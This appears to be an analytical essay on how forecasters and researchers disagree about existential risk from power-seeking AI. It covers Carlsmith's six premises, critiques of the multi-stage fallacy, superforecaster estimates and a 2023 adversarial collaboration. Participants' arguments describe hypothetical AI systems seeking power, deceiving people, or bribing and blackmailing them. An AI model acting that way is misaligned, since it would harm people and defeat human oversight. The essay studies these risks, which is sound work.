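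Lifland's total probability is about 1.4 million times Thorstad's. Alignment difficulty, or whether misaligned systems would be hard to avoid, contributes 47% of that gap. Disempowerment, or whether people would permanently lose to those systems, contributes 36%. Timelines and catastrophe narrow the gap slightly, because Thorstad gave both a higher probability than Lifland did.

These shares are only as reliable as the answers used to calculate them. If two reviewers read premise 3 differently, the method counts the difference in meaning as a difference in probability. It also can't fully explain the estimates of reviewers who don't accept the product of their answers as their overall probability. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65%. Answers on the later premises are particularly unreliable, because a reviewer has to imagine a world in which the earlier ones came true.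 Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment assumes that the alignment premise, which he gave about a one-in-a-thousand chance, is true. If he had been that wrong about alignment, he might well doubt his other views about AI too.

### Does catastrophe need many steps, or does safety?

Soares argued that this problem affects the whole method. People avoid giving very high probabilities because they like to look reasonable. If someone gives each step of an argument about 50%, three steps yield about 12.5% and six yield about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He called this error the multi-stage fallacy.

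Soares argued that the later steps should get much higher probabilities than people give them, because they are conditional on the earlier ones. If the first surprising steps have come true, a common cause is probably behind them, and it is likely to bring about the rest as well. Soares tested himself for this bias. His answers to the three-premise version, 85%, 95% and 95%, multiply to 77%. His quick answers to all six premises multiply to 69%, even though he was describing the same beliefs and knew about the bias.

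Carlsmith's appendix had restated the argument in terms of avoiding disaster, but Soares said this didn't help. If a catastrophe requires all six premises, people survive when any one of them fails, so modest uncertainty about each makes survival look nearly certain. He suggested trying an argument in which survival requires several things at once. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Assigning these 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his own, but they show how someone who assigns moderate probabilities in both arguments can get a 5% risk from Carlsmith's and a 77.5% risk from the alternative.

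Lifland reached a similar conclusion by thinking about board games, where good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. The equivalent for AI is a world in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to take over. Readers may then forget how many companies and governments will be able to build such a system, and that every one of them must either not build it or build it safely. In an invented example, if 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64%.

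Lifland conceded that Carlsmith's framing "should technically be fine". The fourth premise is that *some* deployed systems will cause great damage, so a correct estimate of its probability already accounts for every developer. Lifland objects that people making the estimate don't think of them all. His objection is about how the format elicits probabilities, and he and Carlsmith could agree on it without either changing his causal model.

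Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to happen, and that multiplying is right in those cases, as it would be for the chance of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark. He thought an argument should be split where it naturally divides, and that a common cause linking several steps should become a premise itself. He suggested fast takeoff and general incompetence in society as possible premises of this kind. He also thought that three separate claims are close to the minimum for the AI risk argument: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

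Carlsmith also did not accept that survival needs everything on Soares's list. He thought there was surely some chance of surviving if AI arrives within 20 years, or if a not very competent research community faces a fairly easy problem. He objected to Lifland that the probability of reaching a good future depends on too many other things, including human misuse of aligned AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that one could ask which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are ideal.

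Garfinkel, whose estimate was much lower than Soares's, gives Soares and Lifland some support on the numbers. In the discussion under the *Reviews* post, he said he was surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4%. He would have guessed closer to a couple of percent, and he thought the many steps might have lowered his total. Carlsmith was also sympathetic to this idea. A guess of 2% would be five times Garfinkel's product, a large difference but still small compared with the gap between him and Soares.

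### A diagram for both sides

Catastrophe can depend on several things and survival on several others without contradiction. Carlsmith's premises are stages that a disaster passes through, and Soares's conditions influence whether it gets through them. A single diagram can show both, with an arrow from each of preparation time, the ease of alignment and the quality of the research culture to either the deployment of power-seeking systems or society's failure to stop them. High-impact failures and disempowerment would follow.

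The sides would still disagree about how the three conditions combine. Suppose both accept Soares's illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% and treat the conditions as independent. A strict expert thinks catastrophe is certain unless all three hold, while a lenient one thinks each missing condition raises the risk but leaves a good chance of survival. The lenient expert's figures below are invented.

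| Conditions that hold | Probability | Risk of catastrophe, strict expert | Risk of catastrophe, lenient expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 45% | 100% | 5% |
| One | 27.5% | 100% | 20% |
| None | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| Overall risk | | 77.5% | about 10% |

The two experts draw the same nodes, arrows and signs, and they agree about how likely each condition is. Their probabilities differ only because they disagree about whether the conditions are necessary or merely helpful. Soares and Carlsmith could both accept such a diagram, which would commit them to the view that more time, easier alignment and a more careful research culture all reduce the danger. Soares has stated his view on time at least, telling Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070. The diagram would still need a note that they disagree about how the causes combine.

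Soares and Carlsmith described that dispute differently. Soares guessed that Carlsmith was approaching the subject from "a different angle altogether", one that seemed foreign to him. Carlsmith thought he simply put more weight on favorable values of many variables, including timelines, the speed of takeoff, the ease of alignment and the competence of society, and that these differences added up. That is almost a claim that they share a causal model and disagree about its parameters. But Carlsmith also listed the possibility that some crucial part of the discussion is confused, and he gave some probability to the idea that it is a mistake to think of AI systems as rational agents with goals. Neither man's argument has a node for that possibility, because every node after the first few depends on its being false.

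## Superforecasters given the same six premises

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected answers to Carlsmith's six premises from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom counted as AI experts. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, took it over with a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters filled in nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers, with one new question. Good Judgment also asked for separate forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) will exist, and whether losing control of it will destroy humanity's prospects.

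The superforecasters first answered alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and change their answers. A last round of updates followed in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published the individual answers from the first round and the medians from the last. Because more superforecasters joined on the platform, the first-round and final medians come from overlapping but different groups.

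| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, 2022 | Lowest to highest, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 5% to 91.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 5% to 100% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 0.001% to 100% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 0% to 70% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 0.1% to 100% | 40% |
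| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 0% to 15% | 1% |

### Where the medians differ from Carlsmith's

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely overall than Carlsmith did. Their 2023 medians for those premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5%, while his answers multiply to 25%, about 49 times as high.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that misaligned systems would be hard to avoid, but they were much more optimistic about what would happen once people deployed such systems. An automated summary posted under Carlsmith's article mistakenly listed alignment difficulty among the premises they had rated lower, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, corrected the error in a comment.

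The largest relative difference is on disempowerment, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times the superforecasters' 2023 median. His probabilities for high-impact failures and catastrophe are 2.6 and 2.4 times theirs. Ratios matter more than percentage-point gaps here because the probabilities are multiplied together, though the largest percentage-point gap is on catastrophe (55). The log-ratio method used for the earlier reviewers attributes 65% of the gap between the two products to disempowerment, 30% to high-impact failures and 27% to catastrophe. The first three premises contribute minus 22% because the superforecasters' combined probability for them is higher than Carlsmith's.

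Few superforecasters gave the catastrophe premise a probability near the median. Of the 20 who gave it a single number in 2022, seven answered 20% or less and nine answered 95% or more. Six of the seven low answers came from the AI experts, whose median was 20%, against 96.5% for the others. Carlsmith regards this premise as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics, because it concerns whether a permanent loss of human power to AI would be a catastrophe. Two people could predict the same events and still give it 5% and 95%. Some superforecasters may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, which is narrower than Carlsmith's definition.

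This kind of disagreement isn't about a causal link. If we stop the chain at disempowerment, Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.4% and the superforecasters' 2023 medians to 0.52%, which narrows the gap from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10.

### Why the medians don't multiply to the median total

The six medians from 2023 multiply to about 0.2%, but the median answer for all six premises together was 1%. In 2022 the medians multiplied to 0.9%, more than the median answer of 0.3% for all six together.

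The median of several people's products generally isn't the product of their medians, so neither result has to involve a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, and another gives them 20% and 90%. Each forecaster's product is 18%. If a third forecaster gives both premises 90%, the median for each premise is 90%, and the product of the medians is 81%. If the third instead gives both 20%, the product of the medians is only 4%. The median of the three forecasters' products is 18% in both cases.

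The 2022 answers resemble the first case. Many superforecasters were near the middle of the group on most premises and far below it on one or two, though which ones varied from person to person. A very low answer shrinks the product of that person's six answers but barely changes the median for that premise. The median of these individual products is about 0.14%, less than a sixth of the product of the six medians.

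This makes the product of medians a poor guide to what the group believed, and changes in the product a poor guide to how those beliefs changed. Between the two rounds, the product fell by a factor of about four while the median total roughly tripled, so the two measures suggest opposite conclusions about whether discussion made the superforecasters more or less worried. Because the group's membership also changed, we can't tell from these medians how individual members' views shifted.

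### The multiple stage fallacy

The new question on the form covered the multiple stage fallacy, the error Soares had warned about, in which someone understates a risk by splitting it into many steps. According to the form, this could happen if forecasters didn't fully suppose that the earlier premises were true when judging a later one, or if they avoided probabilities near 0% or 100%. The form then asked whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

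The first error is counting the same doubt twice. A forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that alignment proves very hard, and a 50% chance of disempowerment if it does. His probability of both should be 25%. But if he answers the disempowerment question with his overall probability of disempowerment, which is already 25%, and then multiplies by 50% for alignment, he gets 12.5%.

Carlsmith quotes the question but doesn't tally the replies. The probabilities offer some indirect evidence about the second error. As a group, the superforecasters were willing to give extreme probabilities. Of their 123 numerical answers to the premises in 2022, ten were 99% or higher and ten were 1% or lower. The ten lowest were all for the last three premises.

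Eight of the 21 superforecasters gave at least one premise a probability of 1% or less. That answer alone keeps their overall probability at or below 1%, because the probability that all six premises are true can't exceed the probability of any one of them given the earlier ones. Their low totals are therefore not an effect of too many steps, although they may still have failed to condition properly on the earlier premises when they gave such a low answer.

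The fallacy is a more plausible explanation for forecasters such as those the published list calls AI Expert 7 and Non-expert 7. Both gave every premise at least 20%, yet their overall probabilities were 0.8% and 0.5%. They might well have given a higher overall number if asked for one before seeing the premises. Garfinkel had noticed the same thing about his own answers.

### Comparing the chain with direct estimates

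Each superforecaster also gave a probability for all six premises together. For 17 of them, the published figures allow a proper comparison between that probability and the product of their answers on the individual premises.

| Stated total compared with the person's own product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|
| The same, apart from rounding or a slight difference | 13 |
| Different by less than a factor of two | 2 |
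| Far higher | 2 |

Most of the 13 people whose totals matched probably just multiplied their probabilities for the premises. One gave a total of 0.000009% and another 0.000002%. It's hard to believe that anyone arrived at such figures by thinking about the whole risk at once, especially on a form meant for rough answers. A total calculated from the premises can't serve as an independent check on them, so the matches are probably weaker support for the chain than they appear.

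In the two cases with large gaps, the stated total cannot be the probability that all six premises hold. AI Expert 9's answers multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total was 15%. This expert gave the catastrophe premise only 10%, so the total should have been at most 10%. AI Expert 4's answers multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%, about 700 times as much. Since this expert gave disempowerment 5%, a total of 5% would require every other premise to be certain, but they gave high-impact failures only 7%.

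These two each gave a total exactly equal to their answer on disempowerment. They may have answered the disempowerment question with their overall probability of the outcome and then repeated it, which would be the first of the two errors described in the question about the fallacy. This is simpler than supposing that they had other routes to catastrophe in mind when they gave their totals, though perhaps they did. It's only a guess, and it doesn't explain their low answers on catastrophe.

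The separate forecasts about AGI provide a check that doesn't depend on the premises. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 40% that AGI will exist by 2070. They gave a median probability of 6% that, if it does, humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential by 2200 because people lose control of AGI. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 2.4% that both will happen.

| How the 2023 estimate is reached | What it covers | Probability |
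|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the medians for the six premises | The six-premise path by 2070 | 0.2% |
| Median answer for all six together | The six-premise path by 2070 | 1% |
| Multiplying the medians for AGI and loss of control | AGI by 2070, then catastrophe by 2200 | 2.4% |

The last figure is again a product of medians, so it may not match the group's median estimate of that risk. It also covers disasters up to 130 years later than the six premises do, and it includes any loss of control that ruins humanity's prospects. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is limited to power-seeking and leaves out other forms of misalignment. These differences should lead even people who fully accept the chain to give a higher number, so the gap between 1% and 2.4% is weak evidence that the group had other routes to disaster in mind.

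Human misuse of AI wouldn't show up in this comparison, because neither the six premises nor the AGI question covers it.

The two sets of answers also fit together awkwardly. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that APS systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, but only 40% that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that the two are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he questions whether the definitions justify so large a gap. A total risk of 1% implies a risk of 1.25% if APS systems arrive. If all of that risk lies in worlds where AGI exists by 2070, the risk in those worlds is 2.5%, which is closer to the 6% that the superforecasters gave directly.

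### Who disputed the structure

The superforecasters largely agreed on which premise was least likely. Twenty of them gave a number for alignment difficulty and a single number for every other premise, and 12 of them gave disempowerment their lowest number, or tied it for lowest. High-impact failures came next, with five. This agreement is more specific than their similar totals, because someone could reach a total of 0.2% by thinking that AI is far off, that it will be easy to align, or that people will contain it when it fails.

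Some forecasters with similar totals do differ in this way. Non-expert 2 and AI Expert 5 reached totals of 0.1% and 0.2%. Non-expert 2 thought APS systems had only a 5% chance of being feasible by 2070, but a 40% chance of disempowering humanity if the earlier premises held. AI Expert 5 gave the same two premises 70% and 12%. A sudden advance in AI capabilities should worry Non-expert 2 far more, because it would remove most of their reason for thinking the risk is small.

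AI Expert 8 and Non-expert 6 both put the probability of alignment difficulty at 100%. AI Expert 8 then gave a 0.001% chance of a trillion dollars' worth of damage, while Non-expert 6 gave 100%, with an 80% chance that people would recover. A gap this wide probably reflects more than a difference in optimism. AI Expert 8 may think that something reliably prevents misaligned systems from doing damage, such as testing before deployment or human oversight afterwards, in which case a causal diagram would need a separate node for it. We can't tell from the probability alone what that safeguard would be.

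At least one superforecaster disputed the definition of a node. AI Expert 10 gave two answers to every question, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness", a term that Thorstad and Lifland had also found unclear. The two answers differed enough to distort the medians, so Carlsmith averaged them in the published list. Non-expert 8 gave no answer on alignment difficulty and two on catastrophe, depending on how one read the premise. Non-expert 10 gave a total of "20% or around 0%", which also looks like uncertainty about what the question meant. The other 18 gave ordinary numbers, which are no better evidence of a shared structure than the earlier reviewers' numbers.

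Carlsmith wasn't much persuaded by the superforecasters' written arguments, but he still lowered his estimate somewhat. He reasoned that higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, so lower numbers had to make him less confident. He thought much of the disagreement was about "how much weight do you give to various considerations" rather than which considerations matter. If so, the superforecasters shared most of his causal model but differed on its parameters. He also suspected, however, that good forecasters have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations, and that their written reasons may show little of how they do it.

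## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Carlsmith could learn how the superforecasters reasoned only from what they had written. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters who thought the risk was tiny argue directly with researchers who thought it was large. The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, a kind of study in which opponents have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

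The disagreement had come up in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, the groups might come to share a causal model once they understood each other better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 22 people.

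### Two groups chosen to disagree

The 11 members of the skeptical group had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted 11 people who would put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the people they chose had good public records as forecasters.

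For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with one member of the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The research team moderated about 35 of these calls. The skeptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

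All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which had to begin before 2100 and keep world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's. If AI systems took all power from people but kept billions of them alive in a working economy, Carlsmith would probably call that a catastrophe, but it wouldn't count in this study.

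At least one forecast changed because of that difference. A concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after putting more weight on futures in which AI takes over but people don't die out soon afterwards, which they gave a probability of about 10%. They hadn't become more confident that people would stay in control, so the lower forecast doesn't mean they had moved toward the skeptics' view of AI.

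### What changed in eight weeks

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical group, after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, before | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, and much of this small convergence was a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and one of the three mentioned a public statement on AI risk signed by most of the leading figures in the field.

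Five of the skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one kept the same number, and one corrected a typo. One who raised their forecast had come to worry about a period when AI systems would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior, and compared the danger to that of war between a rising power and an established one. Another who did had come to think that AI might be too useful for people to keep it out of places where it could do harm.

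Participants in adversarial collaborations often find it hard to say whether they changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars questioned said their beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave complicated answers. Some of those scholars had run studies together, whereas the forecasters had mostly arguments to go on, so it is less surprising that the forecasters' views changed little.

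### What both groups accepted

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave mostly the same answers. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is largely theoretical, and that people have controlled other dangerous technologies. Skeptics could explain why the concerned participants thought that alignment was difficult and that developers might be careless.

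The match wasn't perfect. The skeptics made two arguments that aren't separate items in the researchers' list of the concerned group's summaries: that 2100 is too soon, and that there is little reason to think AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. A few concerned participants did say the skeptics had a good point about how long it takes to bring new technology into the economy. Some people on both sides complained that the other side misunderstood them.

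For most of these 22 people, at least, the summaries rule out the possibility that the groups disagreed because they had never understood each other's reasons. But someone can understand an opponent's causal model without accepting it, so the summaries don't show that the groups shared one.

The forecasts are better evidence of agreement. Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. The study defined it as AI that outperforms people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The two groups must therefore disagree mainly about what happens after such AI exists. These skeptics don't fit the common picture of people who doubt that AI will ever become very capable.

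The groups also gave similar total probabilities for a wide set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction through misuse, accident or the AI's own intention, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this its headline finding, reporting that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that period.

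| Median probability | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bad outcome before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row gives the totals of 40% and 30% that Rosenberg and colleagues report. The skeptics' first three medians add up to about 40% rather than 30% because medians taken separately needn't add up to the median total. The concerned group expected any trouble to come this century, while the skeptics expected most of it later.

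Although the groups' totals are similar, the skeptics' comes largely from people using AI badly, while a good part of the concerned group's comes from AI systems that act against people. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction before 2100 add up to only about 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% must come from outcomes that people survive. They gave 4% to a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, twice the concerned group's 2%. The concerned group's medians for extinction add up to 15.5%, including 12 points for AI that kills everyone on purpose, an outcome to which the skeptics gave 0.02%.

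Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They identified these by reading what participants wrote and said, and didn't count how many people held each view.

The participants' names below are aliases. Skeptics have names beginning with A to K, and concerned participants have names beginning with P to Z.

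### How soon AI could be a threat

Participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the skeptical group, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The skeptics expected AI to surpass people at most thinking work this century, but to take another three and a half centuries to displace them.

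In follow-up calls and their written reasons, three skeptics gave several explanations for the delay. Important tasks might remain that only people can do, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines might be slow to gain physical skills, and controlling resources would be hard without them. Useful training data might run short. Companies or governments might also decide against using powerful AI widely. The skeptics' median probability of this happening by 2100 was 20.4%, and the concerned group's was 4%.

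Concerned participants thought the delay would be short. Teshi expected that once AI matched people, it would speed up AI research and soon far surpass them. Quentin thought an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Ume thought clever combinations of existing methods might be enough if computing power kept growing.

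Much of this dispute is about the length of time between two events that both groups expect. James, a skeptic, said that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He said AI would have to become that capable, then become misaligned, and then try to kill everyone, all of which takes time. A concerned participant could accept the same steps and expect them to happen within ten years.

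If an AI can't do great harm without physical machines of its own, the causal model needs another node, *advanced robotics*, as a necessary condition for catastrophe. In his reply, Quentin treats robotics as one of several routes to power. A skeptic who thinks robots are necessary would disagree with him about how the causes combine, even if they agreed on when good robots will arrive.

A rough calculation suggests that timing can't be the whole explanation. If a skeptic thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will displace humans by 2450, spread evenly over the years from 2023, about 9% falls before 2100. The median concerned participant expects displacement by 2045, so their probability of displacement by 2100 is between 50% and 100%. Even if every catastrophe required displacement first, timing would account for a factor of roughly 6 to 11, while the final medians differ by a factor of 167.

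### How common dangerous goals are

The skeptics mostly granted that an AI could develop goals that lead it to kill people, but they saw no strong reason to expect it. Gus said that an AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hateful, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, which he thought some other skeptics would find high. He added that it might be just as happy to spend its time on pure mathematics. Blake drew a comparison with cockroaches, saying that people kill the ones in their kitchens but nobody sets out to hunt down every one on Earth.

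Other skeptics thought that the way people build AI would work against dangerous goals. Dean argued that deceiving people uses up a system's resources and complicates its behavior, so a deceptive system is unlikely to perform as well as an honest one. Ash argued similarly that even predators use violence sparingly because they may get hurt. One skeptic fully expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power, but thought it would have fairly humane values because it would have learned from human data and from earlier AI systems.

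The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. Stella argued that this can apply even to an AI whose goals have limits, and that limits that would prevent it are hard to write down. She also expected that someone would eventually build a highly intelligent system with an unlimited goal. An AI that is safe because it can't do much wouldn't be able to stop that system.

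Stella also doubted that training on human data would produce human values. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like it. Similarly, an AI could learn to imitate people without acquiring whatever makes them behave as they do, and then act quite differently from them in situations unlike its training data.

These skeptics don't share a single causal model. Gus keeps the link from capable AI to lethal goals but gives it only 15%, which is still far too high to explain a forecast of 0.1% unless other steps are also unlikely. Dean thinks pressure to perform well makes deception less likely, while many of the concerned think greater capability makes it more likely, so they disagree about the sign of a link. The skeptic who expects a humane AI to take power accepts that capability leads to control but rejects the next link, from control to catastrophe.

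The two groups also used "dangerous goals" to mean different things. Flint asked why anyone should assume "relentlessly hostile intent" when people would be irrelevant to such an AI. But many in the concerned group were worried about that indifference. Xander pointed out that people depend on the matter at the surface of the Earth, which an AI could use for something else. Arguing that an AI wouldn't hate people doesn't answer this concern, because an AI could kill people without hating them, and most of the animals that people have wiped out weren't their enemies. The causal model should have separate nodes for wanting to kill people and for not caring whether they live. One skeptic raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they came to think it more likely that an AI would have no connection with people at all.

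### How hard it is to kill everyone

"Extinction or near-extinction is really hard", James wrote. People are resilient and some live in remote places, so an AI that killed most of them would still have to find the rest. Skeptics thought extinction or near-extinction was unlikely even if an AI had already done terrible damage.

The concerned group replied that the step would be fairly easy once an AI had got that far. Riley thought that a system misaligned enough to kill 60% of the population wouldn't care about sparing the rest. It might kill them to get energy and materials, to stop them resisting, or as a side effect of building on a huge scale. Xander asked why an AI that could easily kill 90% of people would leave the Earth's resources to the survivors.

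Participants also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of the population within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. Dividing each group's final median for existential catastrophe by this figure gives a rough probability that a disaster on that scale would become an existential catastrophe.

| | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio |
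|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Existential catastrophe, given such a disaster | about 63% | about 12% | 5.2 |
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

On the logarithmic scale used earlier for Carlsmith's reviewers, about a third of the gap comes from the difficulty of killing everyone who survives the initial catastrophe, and two thirds comes from the earlier steps. This calculation treats each group's medians as one person's estimates, and it ignores slower catastrophes that don't kill 60% of people in five years. Still, it suggests that the skeptics would be far less worried than the other group even if the question were about mass death rather than extinction.

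The disagreement about killing the last survivors is mainly about probability, since both sides accept that an AI could kill most people without killing everyone. It matters so much here because of how the study defined the outcome. Carlsmith's chain has no step that requires killing the last survivors, so a skeptic whose doubts are mostly about that step might give Carlsmith's final outcome a much higher probability without changing any belief about AI.

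### How well society would respond

Skeptics expected people to act when AI became dangerous. Hank thought that if AI systems caused more and more harm, people would try to stop them or shut them down. James said AI experts underestimated how many safeguards there would be and how much imperfect safeguards can help. Blake thought people's collective instinct for self-preservation was much stronger than the concerned group believed.

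The concerned group pointed to the incentives to continue developing AI. Riley expected economic, political and academic rewards for advancing AI whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Zoe argued that the more valuable people expect AI to be, the harder international coordination becomes, because no country will want to do without it. Teshi called the leading laboratories reckless and said they skipped simple safety measures they could afford.

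These accounts fit together in a single diagram. Visible danger makes a strong response more likely, the value of AI makes it less likely, and a strong response makes catastrophe less likely. Several skeptics listed careless developers and commercial incentives among the best arguments on the other side. Concerned participants lowered their forecasts when the public response in the spring of 2023 was stronger than they had expected. Both sides therefore seem to agree on the links and their signs but disagree about which influence will be stronger.

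Their models were still not equally complete. Even when both groups would accept a factor in a diagram, it can be central to one group's reasoning and an afterthought in the other's. One concerned participant who cited regulation said they had not really included it in their original model, and adding it lowered their forecast from 21% to 18%. Another went from 60% to 30%, partly because they now thought coordination and a slowdown were more likely. In the final survey, some skeptics named society's response as their main disagreement with the concerned group, while no concerned participant named policy.

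### Blake and Wesley

Parts of a recorded call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, raise the question of whether the skeptics' numbers came from any causal chain. Blake's forecast was 0.2%.

Blake told Wesley that he objected to the whole "logic train" that led to bad outcomes, because he thought it oversimplified the world. He wasn't dismissing the individual points in the argument for AI risk. He said people had put a lot of time and thought into these scenarios and had made them look reasonable, but that theories usually fail when tested against reality unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. He also warned against concentrating on the technology, since people would make the decisions, through politics and regulation.

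Wesley noticed that he and Blake disagreed about something more general than AI. As he understood Blake, the future could go many ways, so there was little reason to worry so much about the bad ones. Wesley agreed that there were many possible futures, but thought that "very few of them leave humans alive". He also thought comparisons with past events were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, and preferred to argue about AI directly.

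A forecast of 0.2% could easily come from a chain. Six steps with a probability of about 35% each multiply to roughly that. But in this exchange Blake didn't say which step he found unlikely. He doubted that a chain of this kind could tell anyone much about the future. That doubt can be written as another probability:

P = t × c + (1 − t) × b

Here t is the probability that the chain is a good guide to how AI will develop, c is the probability of catastrophe if it is, and b is the probability if it isn't. The invented figures below show three ways someone like Blake might use the formula.

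| | t | c | b | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no trust in the chain | 0.5% | 30% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Little trust in the chain | 10% | 30% | 0.05% | 3% |
| Little trust in the chain, and doubts about its steps | 10% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Someone in the top row agrees with a worried expert about every node, link and number in the chain, but to arrive at 0.2% he has to be 99.5% sure that the chain is a bad guide. That is a lot of confidence for someone who distrusts confident predictions. With 10% trust in the chain, which is still strong suspicion, the result is 3%. General distrust of long arguments leads to a number as low as Blake's only if the distrust is extreme.

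The bottom row is probably closest to Blake's case. Elsewhere in the project he gave reasons for doubting particular steps. He thought people would protect themselves and an AI would have little reason to exterminate anyone. He also thought AI able to build extinction-level technology would probably arrive eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years. His forecast could have come from both these doubts and his suspicion of the method.

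Other participants acknowledged that their forecasts depended only loosely on a chain. One skeptic answered a series of questions taken from Carlsmith, and his answers implied a probability about a hundredth of the 0.2% he had been giving. He explained that he had been "hedging up", partly because the future is so uncertain and partly because he disliked forecasting 0%. He then lowered his forecast to 0.1%, still about 50 times what his own chain implied. Another skeptic doubled his forecast because most people's were higher. A third admitted that he had argued with himself over the number of zeros and settled it with "very little in the way of logic".

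Teshi, at the other extreme, put extinction at around 60% and also said that this wasn't a strong claim about any specific causal pathway. She expected people to lose control to any AI much more capable than they are. The AI's aims would then determine what happened to the planet, much as people now shape most of the Earth's surface regardless of what other mammals might prefer. She thought this was the default, so she didn't need to know the steps.

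### Which outcome needs explaining

The two groups had spent weeks talking to each other, but Teshi saw the same contrast between them that Soares had drawn when he reviewed Carlsmith's premises. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction, a style she called "default-success", while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of the steps that survival requires, which she called "default-failure".

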